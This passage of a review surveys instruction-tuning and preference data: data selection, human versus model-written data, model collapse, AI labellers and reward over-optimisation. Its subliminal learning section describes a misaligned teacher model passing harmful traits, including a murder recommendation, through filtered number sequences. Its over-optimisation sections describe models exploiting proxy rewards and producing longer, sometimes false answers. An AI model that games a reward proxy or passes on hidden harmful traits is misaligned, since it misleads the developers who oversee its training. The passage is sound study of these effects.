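The size of the selection also matters. As it approaches the whole pool, every method ends up with nearly the same data, so large differences are possible only when the selection is small. But scoring the pool takes the same computation however few examples a developer keeps, and that computation could instead be used to train on more random examples. Ivison and colleagues found that, once the computation for scoring was counted, RDS+ beat random selection only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more.

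The choice of test can reverse a result. In the experiment with 326,000 examples, the model trained on data selected by IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, compared with 33.9 for the model trained on randomly selected data. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, the IFD model scored 17.0 and the random-selection model scored 81.5. Han and Huang found a similar split with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact requirements such as a word limit. In all four of their settings, training on all the data beat every selection method on IFEval.

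Results also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. Ivison and colleagues used examples from each test as the target for LESS, and it beat random selection. Xia and colleagues wanted one model for all purposes, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target, and LESS lost to random selection in three of four settings. That is a fair test of LESS as a general filter, but its developers designed it to select data for a specific task. When Yang and colleagues ran LESS and RDS+ on their low-rated examples, LESS beat random selection on both models, while RDS+ with its default settings did worse than random selection.

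Many of these comparisons rest on a single run per method, and results can vary a lot between runs. Xia and colleagues' five random sets differed by 1.0 to 2.4 points in average score, depending on the model and pool. Yang and colleagues trained Mistral twice on their whole pool, changing only the random seed, and the two models' MMLU scores differed by about 15 points.

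## Is training data written by models as good as data written by people?

Nearly all the pools in the last section came at least partly from models. Whether a model's text is as good as a person's depends on whether the text is an instruction or an answer, since the two can have different writers. People wrote both the instructions and the answers in Dolly and OpenAssistant, two datasets from April 2023. In chat logs such as WildChat, people wrote the instructions and a model answered them. A model wrote nearly all of Alpaca. In a method called *backtranslation*, some researchers take a web page that a person wrote and have a model write an instruction that the page could answer.

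### Data from employees and volunteers

Databricks made the first Dolly in March 2023 by training an older open base model on Alpaca's examples. In his blog post *Hello Dolly*, Willison (2023) thought it a shame that Databricks had reused "license-encumbered" data and expected somebody to make a free replacement soon. Databricks made one itself within weeks by asking its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and creative prose, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). It specified eight categories of instruction, seven of them from the InstructGPT paper, and told contributors to use no web source except Wikipedia. They wrote about 15,000 pairs. Willison noted in *Free Dolly* that none of the data derived from GPT-3 and that anyone could reuse it under a Creative Commons licence.

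*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers wrote prompts, answered them as the assistant, rated messages and ranked competing answers. Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards, and moderators had a "Trollboard" of the users who drew the most complaints. The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, or about 21,000 hours of work if the average task took two minutes.

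The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which 8,576 are synthetic. Its unpaid contributors were evidently more willing to write prompts than answers. Writing prompts was so popular that the site held a lottery to decide which ones would go forward, while answering took more effort and sometimes research. When the dataset came out, 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations contained only an opening prompt, and 10,968 were complete.

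The data is not representative, even though thousands of volunteers contributed to it. Most of it is in English and Spanish, and a small number of enthusiasts wrote a large share. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26.

Kilcher and colleagues report that training on the volunteers' conversations consistently improved base models, although in their own results the average score of Pythia 12B on standard language tasks slipped from 60.33 to 60.28. Falcon 40B improved from 72.29 to 74.04 after training on only the top-ranked conversations. This version also earned a rating of 1192 from pairwise comparisons of answers, above ChatGPT's 1110. On OpenAI's collection of test tasks, however, it scored 0.26 and ChatGPT scored 0.87. Mixing in other instruction datasets raised Falcon's score on those tasks to 0.44 but lowered its pairwise rating to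 1053. The volunteers' answers, like LIMA's, seem to have taught models an appealing style better than they taught skills.

### Instructions from an empty prompt

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, collected instructions without writing any. They gave Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models continued the text with something a user might ask, such as what material to use for building a nest. The researchers then submitted each question normally and recorded the answer.

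The method needs no seed tasks, whereas Self-Instruct needed 175. A thousand examples cost $0.12 in rented computing with the 8-billion-parameter model as teacher and $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with almost $10 for a thousand Alpaca examples.

Magpie's success is surprising because instruction tuning usually doesn't train a model to write questions. Xu and colleagues find that the method works even on models trained this way, and they suggest that these models retain some implicit memory of the instructions they saw. If so, Magpie partly recovers Meta's private training prompts, and any of those prompts that people wrote would have influenced this "fully synthetic" data too.

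The researchers trained the Llama 3 8B base model on samples of Magpie and on other public datasets. The third column below gives the *length-controlled* win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts the LLM judge's verdicts for the length of the answers:

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct method, Llama 3 8B as teacher | 100,000 | 7.21 | – |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.52 | 42.91 |
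| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.62 | 48.75 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 1 million | 12.89 | 67.02 |
| Magpie, 8B teacher, filtered | 300,000 | 22.66 | 52.24 |
| Magpie, 70B teacher, filtered | 300,000 | 25.08 | 47.92 |
| Meta's own post-training | over 10 million | 22.92 | 71.72 |

The most informative comparison is between Magpie and Self-Instruct, because the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote both datasets. Training on the Magpie data, even unfiltered, gave a score of 21.99, three times the score from the Self-Instruct data. The Magpie dataset had three times as many examples, but adding examples had previously done little to improve Self-Instruct's results, so most of the difference probably came from how the instructions were obtained.

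The lead over WildChat is harder to interpret, because the two datasets differ in both their instructions and their answers.

Magpie helped much less with mathematics. More than half of the instructions generated by the 70-billion-parameter teacher are requests for information, and few require reasoning. Xu and colleagues generated another 150,000 examples using system prompts that described the teacher as a chatbot for mathematics, code or reasoning. Adding these raised the GSM8K score from 47.92 to 63.08. An empty prompt produces the model's most typical questions, so a developer who wants other kinds has to specify them.

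### The same teacher for both sets

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that the WildChat comparison lacks. They took the opening messages of about 454,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a public chat site where people try out different models. They discarded the answers in the log and had one of Magpie's own teachers write new ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of their examples and Magpie's, and had GPT-4 Turbo score the results from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations:

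| Model that wrote the answers | Examples in each set | People's instructions | Magpie's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

The gaps are several times the variation between repeated answers from the same trained model, which was about 0.1. Ma and colleagues attribute them entirely to the instructions. That goes slightly too far, because they kept only the new answers that a model rated highest, 11% of them for the Llama comparison and 44% for the Gemma one. Magpie's developers also filtered much of their data, but not necessarily as severely. The Gemma result doesn't depend on this filtering, though. Training on all 453,671 examples with Gemma's answers gave 6.40, still well above Magpie's 5.82, although with more than twice as much data.

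A third comparison, with 300,000 examples in each set, came out at 6.54 to 6.40, but the two sets had different teachers. One base model, OLMo 2 13B, went against the trend, scoring 6.49 with people's instructions and 6.85 with Magpie's. The Magpie set in that comparison included multi-turn conversations, while Ma and colleagues had used only opening messages. The model trained on their data scored higher on the first turn of each test conversation, 7.50 to 7.16, but much lower on the second, 5.39 to 6.50.

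The choice of test may have slightly favored the instructions written by people, since MT-Bench comes from the same research group as the chat log. But the result makes sense, because people bring models problems they actually have, often with a long text attached. In a later count, WildChat inputs averaged 400 tokens, compared with 33 for Magpie.

Ma and colleagues also trained the same base model on the log's original answers, which various models had written in 2023. Even when they kept only the best available answer to each instruction, the trained model scored 4.15. It scored 6.82 when trained on Llama 3.1 405B's answers to the same pool of instructions. Replacing the answers raised the score by 2.7 points, about four times the gain from replacing Magpie's instructions with human-written ones. Alpaca-GPT4 had also shown the benefit of replacing answers two years earlier. A developer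 who can improve only the instructions or the answers should usually improve the answers, and the best way to do that now is often to generate them with a newer model.

### Instructions built from documents

Models may write dull instructions because they aren't given anything to ask about. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a web document and had it imagine who might be reading it and why that person would want help. The model then wrote an instruction. For example, given an abstract about genetic tests on thyroid samples, it imagined a medical researcher working on a diagnostic tool. It then wrote an instruction asking how to design a tool that detects several mutations at once and avoids a named weakness of the current test.

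To test whether the documents helped, Zhu and colleagues also had a model write instructions from examples of human instructions alone. They then trained on 100,000 of each kind. The model trained on the document-based set scored 15.63 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 58.30 on GSM8K. Those trained on the sets without documents scored about 10.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and between 43.8 and 45.3 on GSM8K. The document-based set did better even though it was written by Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model than the Llama 3 70B that wrote the others.

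Zhu and colleagues had deliberately included documents about mathematics and code. Without those documents, the GSM8K score fell to 50.34, so more than half of the advantage in mathematics came from the choice of subjects, but the AlpacaEval score hardly changed, at 15.50. The document-based set had also passed a filter for demanding instructions, which may explain some of its lead.

In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also used documents for the answers. They selected web texts in the humanities and social sciences, had a model clean them up, and backtranslated each one into an instruction. The model then answered the instruction with the document in view. Qwen3 8B trained on 230,000 of these examples averaged 57.84 across eight abilities, compared with 54.59 for Magpie, 53.36 for Zhu and colleagues' dataset and 51.66 for WildChat.

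Two kinds of synthetic instruction beat real ones in this comparison, but the answers in WildChat come from much older models than the Qwen3 model behind HSS-Synth, and Ma and colleagues showed how much the answering model matters. HSS-Synth's lead over Magpie also comes entirely from writing and emotional perception, the abilities closest to the subjects that HSS-Synth covers. Averaged over the other six abilities, Magpie leads by 59.0 to 58.6. Ma and colleagues' result therefore still holds for instructions that a model makes up without a source document. Document-based instructions might match people's, but a fair test would need the same model to answer both sets.

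HSS-Synth also provides a small piece of evidence about human-written answers. On a 12-part rubric, the cleaned-up web documents scored 50.75 as answers to the backtranslated instructions. The model's answers scored 54.29 without the document and 54.89 with it. These are only quality ratings, and the model that wrote the answers was also the pipeline's usual grader, so it may have favoured its own prose. A simpler reason for the documents' lower score is that nobody wrote them to answer those instructions, so a text written by a person is not automatically a good demonstration.

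### Is a stronger teacher always better?

If the answers matter most, the obvious choice is to get them from the strongest model available. Ma and colleagues' English results support this. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than Gemma 2 27B on MT-Bench, and all four base models did better when trained on Llama's answers than on Gemma's.

The order was reversed in Japanese. The researchers translated the instructions by machine and had the same two models answer in Japanese. All five base models did better when trained on Gemma's answers, by 0.59 to 1.35 points, although Gemma has a fifteenth as many parameters as the other teacher. Ma and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but Gemma also scored 0.32 points higher on the Japanese test itself. That doesn't explain why the gap was larger between the models trained on their answers than between the teachers themselves. A developer who chose a teacher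 by size or English scores would have picked the worse one for Japanese.

Magpie provides a clearer counterexample. Before filtering, data from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter teachers scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2.0 (21.99 and 21.65). The larger teacher's data did better after filtering, but worse on GSM8K, and it cost nine times as much.

Much the same group followed this up later in 2024 with *Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 20 models answer the same instructions, trained five base models on the answers, and found that larger teachers often did no better than smaller ones from the same family. They attribute this to compatibility, because a student can learn little from an excellent answer if it is too unlike anything the student would write. A reward model's score for the answers therefore predicted their usefulness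 poorly. They got better predictions by dividing that score by a quantity that grows with the student's loss on the answers, so that text to which the student assigns very low probability counts for less.

Later work on reasoning found the same pattern. In 2025, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* reported that models of up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from short solutions, or from smaller teachers, than from a strong teacher's long solutions. *OpenThoughts*, from a different collaboration in the same year, compared teachers for mathematics, code and science and found that QwQ-32B produced better training data than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the tests. All these teachers were far more capable than the students, so the results don't support using weak teachers. Among teachers this capable, test scores are a poor guide to how useful a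 teacher's training data will be, and a small trial run is a better one.

### Model collapse

These experiments cover one round of training, from a teacher to a student. A more general objection to synthetic data is that if the student's output trains the next model, and so on, each round can lose some of the variety in the original data, a process known as *model collapse*.

Sampling alone is enough to cause it. Suppose that one in every hundred answers in a human-written dataset asks the user a clarifying question. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes a hundred answers to train its successor. The probability that none of them asks a question is

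$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If none of the hundred answers asks a clarifying question, a successor trained only on them will never ask one, and neither will any model trained on its output. If three of them do, the next model starts from 3%. Sampling doesn't raise or lower the proportion on average, but a behaviour that reaches zero cannot come back. After ten rounds, clarifying questions have disappeared in more than 80% of cases. Real datasets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer behaviours, and real models add errors.

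Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this over several generations. The models first lost rare content and later became incoherent. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

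Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that nobody has to throw the old data away. They compared replacing the data in every round with adding the new data to everything collected before. In a simple case, linear regression, they could calculate the result exactly. If one round of training gives a test error of $E$, then after $n$ rounds

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE, \qquad E_{\text{add}} \le E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64\,E$$

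When each new batch is added to the earlier data, the second batch is half of the total, the third is a third, and so on. Each batch contributes error in proportion to the square of its share, so later batches add less and less. After 20 rounds, the error has grown by a factor of less than 1.64, compared with 20 when each batch replaces the one before. In experiments with small language models, test loss rose when the researchers replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they added to it.

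The reply is convincing that models need not collapse, but less convincing that synthetic data is harmless, since error still grows to 1.64 times its original size before leveling off. Adding data also makes each round of training more expensive. *Collapse or Thrive?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that performance declined slowly instead of collapsing when the pool of data grew but each model trained on a sample of fixed size. *Strong Model Collapse*, also from 2024, argues that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because the paper defines collapse as a limit on improvement, while they define it as error that grows without bound.

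Both sides mostly assume that nobody checks the synthetic text before training on it, but developers of instruction datasets usually filter the answers, take new instructions from users and bring in newer teachers. Each of these steps adds information that the student's predecessor did not have. Collapse is therefore a good reason to keep original human data and to watch for disappearing behaviours, such as the clarifying questions in the example, but a weak reason to avoid a single round of training on a teacher's answers.

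### Traits that filters cannot see

A teacher model can also pass on traits that are not apparent in the text it writes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl over 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12% before training.

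Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers took a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions. One answer recommended murder to a user who was tired of her husband. Students of a normal teacher almost never gave harmful answers.

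The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model or a very similar one. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. Cloud and colleagues also prove a limited version of the result. If a teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The numbers reflect small changes in the teacher's weights, not a coded message about owls that another reader could find. A student with nearly identical weights changes in a similar way when it learns to reproduce the numbers.

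*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a follow-up from later in 2025, traced most of the transfer to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have made different predictions. It also found the effect to be fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

Most of the datasets in this section do not meet the condition, because their teachers and students have different base models. The Magpie data written by Llama 3 8B Instruct does meet it, because the student was that model's own base model. The condition is also met whenever a company trains a new version of a model on the old version's output. In those cases, developers cannot establish that the examples are safe by reading and filtering them alone. They also have to know how the teacher behaves.

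### How human is human-written data?

Paying people to write text no longer guarantees that they wrote it themselves. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then used a classifier and keystroke records to look for text pasted from a model. Their paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that 33% to 46% of the workers used a model. The study was small, and models are particularly good at summarising, so the figure may not apply to other work. A larger follow-up that year put the proportion at around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to copy and paste reduced it by about half.

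OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid, but leaderboards gave them an incentive to contribute more, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some may have entered text by automated means. Developers label a dataset as human-written based on how they collected it, and they can seldom verify that people wrote all the text. Datasets collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are less likely to contain model-written text labelled as human.

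Whether a model or a person wrote the data still matters legally. In 2025, OpenAI's terms still banned using its models' output to develop competing models, a rule that had applied to Alpaca, and Anthropic and Google had similar rules. Developers of open models have been relaxing such restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 3, the teacher model for the original Magpie data, prohibited using its output to improve other language models. Three months later, the licence for Llama 3.1 allowed this, provided the resulting model's name began with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under terms that expressly permit training other models on its output. Ma and colleagues chose their teacher models partly for their licence terms, and discarded the answers in the chat log because proprietary models had written some of them.

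## Can a language model replace paid annotators?

A model can also replace annotators in choosing the better of two answers. In 2023, this cut the cost of a comparison from 30 cents to about one cent, and the model agreed with the human majority almost as often as another person did. But assistants trained on the model's labels have sometimes performed as well as those trained on people's labels and sometimes worse.

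### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Researchers trying a new training method need preference pairs to train on and more comparisons to test whether it worked. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to provide both without paying people every time. They instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples, then had it write two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Both people and models labelled the pairs.

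The human annotators were Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers tested 34 and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, so GPT-4 had some influence on which workers' judgements were used. The workers earned 25 cents per pair. The full cost was $300 per thousand pairs, and the other five cents per pair probably went to Amazon in fees.

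Each of the thirteen simulated annotators combined a model with a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used text-davinci-003. One prompt included an instruction to prefer long answers, and another included an instruction to prefer short ones. Labeling a thousand pairs with this pool cost $12. For training data, Dubois and colleagues replaced a random half of the pool's labels with coin flips. Half of the coin flips picked the other answer, so about 25% of all the labels were reversed. This halved the cost to $6, since a coin flip needs no call to a model.

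| Annotators | 1,000 pairs | The 10,000 training pairs | Testing one model on 805 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $300 | $3,000 | $242 |
| Simulated pool | $12 | $120 | about $10 |
| Simulated pool with coin flips | $6 | $60 | not used |

Researchers pay for training labels once, but they need a new test for every model. Testing a hundred models would cost $24,200 with human annotators and about $970 with the simulated pool.

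### Why agreement is not enough

Dubois and colleagues compared simulated and human labels with the majority vote of three people. The simulated pool agreed with the majority 65% of the time, and a person who was not one of the three agreed 66% of the time. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the response pairs must have been hard to judge.

An agreement rate measures how often an annotator makes mistakes, but not whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two annotators have the same agreement rate, and each chooses the worse answer in a third of pairs. The first does so because of lapses in attention, and the second always because the worse answer contains a list. With enough labels, a reward model can average out the first annotator's mistakes, but it will learn the second annotator's preference for lists.

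The researchers therefore also measured *variance*, which is how often a label differs from the majority of three others from the same kind of annotator. It was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the simulated pool and 0.43 for the pool with coin flips. A single GPT-4 prompt had a variance of only 0.1. The researchers had set GPT-4 to always give its most likely output, so most of the remaining variation probably came from showing the two answers in random order.

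Dubois and colleagues measured *bias* by comparing the majority vote of four simulated annotators with that of four people. The two majorities differed on 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the simulated annotators. The researchers describe this as low, but models and people still disagreed on about one pair in three after voting had removed some of the randomness.

Label variance matters a great deal when studying over-optimisation. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The thirteen simulated annotators with random label flips reproduced this pattern, but with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that developers could safely optimise for much longer, and that choosing the best of 1,024 answers worked far better than reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did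 better with human labels.

Randomly reversing 25% of the labels caused most of the over-optimisation. When Dubois and colleagues used the thirteen annotators without these reversals, the win rate kept rising. They also tried reversing 17.5% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimisation, not as an estimate of how often people make mistakes. The resulting labels also varied more than people's did, so random mistakes may not fully explain the over-optimisation seen with human labels.

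The simulator ranked training methods well, which was its main purpose. Across ten systems, the ranking from simulated training and testing had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human labels and human judges. Some of these comparisons were easy, such as GPT-4 against a base model. Among the six systems the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, with two neighbouring systems swapped.

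### How optimisation makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in detail at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model, optimised answers against the proxies, and checked how the gold score changed.

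They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. A larger $\beta$ makes the score fall sooner. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.35 when $n$ is 16 and 2.44 when $n$ is 1,024. Under the formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak is at $n = 16$, only 36% of the peak improvement would remain with 1,024 answers. With about 4,200, the chosen answer would be no better on average than a single attempt, although the proxy would score it much higher.

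The answer with the highest proxy score is probably good when there are only four to choose from, but several thousand answers may well include one with a serious fault that happens to raise its score, and the search will select it.

Gao and colleagues' labels contained no random mistakes, because the gold model's higher-scoring answer always won. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require noisy labels. They also show that simple noise in the reward would not be enough to make the gold score fall. Let $X$ be the true reward and $Z$ independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. If the proxy score is $\hat{x} = X + Z$, the expected true reward is

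$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the proxy score is real. The real gain is smaller than the rise in the score, but it is never negative. A real decline requires less well-behaved noise, or errors that depend on the content of the answers.

Coin flips caused a fall in AlpacaFarm probably because noisy labels left the reward model with more mistakes. Unlike random errors in the labels, these mistakes are fixed once training is over, so the model overrates the same answers every time. If annotators choose answer A with probability $p$, reversing a quarter of their labels at random changes this to $0.25 + 0.5p$. A 90% preference becomes 70%, and a 60% preference becomes 55%. The same answer still wins on average, but by half the margin, and a close preference takes roughly four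 times as many labels to detect equally well.

The coin flips therefore had much the same effect as making the dataset smaller. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't help at all. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of dataset size, so a developer can't use their formulas to work out how many labels to buy.

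Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not solve the problem either. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### The most realistic labels trained the worst model

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge models trained on different labels. These are the models' win rates against text-davinci-003. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT:

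| Training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best of 16 answers, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Instruction tuning only | 44% |
| PPO, simulated pool with coin flips | 43% |

GPT-4's labels gave about half the improvement that human labels did. The human labels may have had an advantage because the crowdworkers who judged the models came from the same small group that labelled the training pairs. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point gap is probably real but could easily be much smaller or larger.

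With the realistic simulator, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when the simulator did the judging, but gave no improvement when people did. The simulator can still rank methods well because the added noise makes it a more faithful copy of human labelling, but its labels lack whatever made the human ones useful. Developers should use a consistent annotator if they want to train an assistant on a model's labels, and add noise if they want to predict how a method will behave with human labels.

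Preference training also made answers much longer. The instruction-tuned model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 683 after 40 steps of PPO on human labels. Answers from best-of-16 sampling averaged 565 characters. With simulated labels, PPO reached 637 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80. The paper's main text gives the 637 figure in tokens, which must be a mistake, because its table uses characters and the researchers limited answers to 300 tokens. Both human and simulated annotators tended to choose the longer of two answers.

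Some of the added text was false. When asked who made Berlin, the instruction-tuned model credited "the German people". The model trained on human labels gave a short history of the city that called Otto von Bismarck, Germany's first chancellor, its mayor. The model trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans had conquered Berlin and renamed it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether preference training improved the models' knowledge or accuracy.

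### Using a model's labels for the finished assistant

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a model's labels to train an assistant at Anthropic, an AI company. Their crowdworkers had previously rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the earlier assistant trained on those labels often refused to discuss controversial questions. They replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with a model's labels based on roughly ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

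Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to produce harmful answers. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then prompted it to criticise and rewrite its answer, and the new version advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. They instruction-tuned a model on such rewritten answers. The tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to one of a set of principles. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness.

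The model's labels replaced only some of the human labels. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmlessness, but the researchers had told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, so the old and new assistants were trained to different standards. The crowdworkers' preference is good evidence that written principles can produce the behaviour developers want, but weaker evidence that a model applies a given standard better than people do.

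With written principles, developers can change a sentence instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels, and outsiders can read the principles. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles ad hoc, and that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and model labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had Google's PaLM 2 relabel pairs that humans had already labeled, showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the results. They then trained a separate reward model on each set of labels and used each one to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2.

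People preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful conversation. They preferred the model trained on human labels to the starting model 73% and 64% of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. They rated 88% of its answers to potentially harmful requests as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

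Human labels had a clear lead in AlpacaFarm but not in the study by Lee and colleagues. One possible reason is that they took their human labels from older datasets, so the people judging the models were probably not the people who had labelled the training data. The tasks also differed, and summarising a short post gives a labeller a fairly clear standard.

The labelling model did not have to be larger than the model in training. When Lee and colleagues used a labeller of the same size for summarization, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. They then removed the reward model and had the small labeller score answers directly during reinforcement learning, which raised the figure to 74%. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, so it can become out of date as training changes the answers. Scoring new answers directly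 avoids this problem, though the labeller's own biases remain.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 to score a large public dataset of answers from many models. A reward model trained only on these scores agreed with human preferences 66.8% of the time, averaged over four test sets, which was more than six points better than earlier open reward models. Adding other open preference datasets raised the average by another three or four points. The added data seems to have shared sources with most of the test sets, which may explain some of that gain.

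### Sending only some pairs to people

One possible compromise is to combine a few human labels with many AI labels. Liu and colleagues describe a model's label as a possibly biased substitute for a human comparison. Adding more AI labels reduces the random error but not the bias, and human labels are needed to detect that bias. Lee and colleagues trained on both kinds together and found no improvement over human labels alone, so it may matter which pairs people label.

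Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to choose which pairs of answers people should label. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then look for labels that disagree with the reward model's scores. If the model scores the other answer much higher, they reverse the label without asking anyone. People label the less clear-cut cases. The researchers add these human labels to the training data four times over, so that the many AI labels don't outweigh them, and repeat the process with a new reward model.

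They trained models on several versions of two datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the results with an instruction-tuned model:

| Preference labels | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of pairs chosen at random for human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% chosen by RLTHF for human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
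| Human labels, corrected | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Choosing the pairs carefully clearly worked better than choosing them at random, but the experiment used no new human labels. When the method needed a human label, Xu and colleagues took it from the corrected version of the dataset. They had made that version by training a reward model on the original human labels and reversing the labels it disagreed with, which were a quarter of the labels for conversations and a fifth of those for summaries.

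The corrections may well have removed many mistakes, since they improved the trained models. They also made the labels more consistent with what a reward model can learn, which should make the task easier for RLTHF. Real annotators would make some of the mistakes that the corrections removed, so a developer would probably need to have annotators label more than 6% or 7% of the pairs to get the same result. The original human labels were barely better than GPT-4o's on either dataset.

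People can also guide a model's labels by example. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers found human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and put them in the prompt, and several models then voted on the new pair. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier produced the labels from a model's internal activity. Four people compared the resulting models with ones trained on 50,000 original labels. They preferred the models trained on the classifier's labels when the training method was IPO, a relative of DPO, but not when it was DPO, which was more sensitive to labelling mistakes, so whether labels are good enough can depend on the training method.

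### What labels cost

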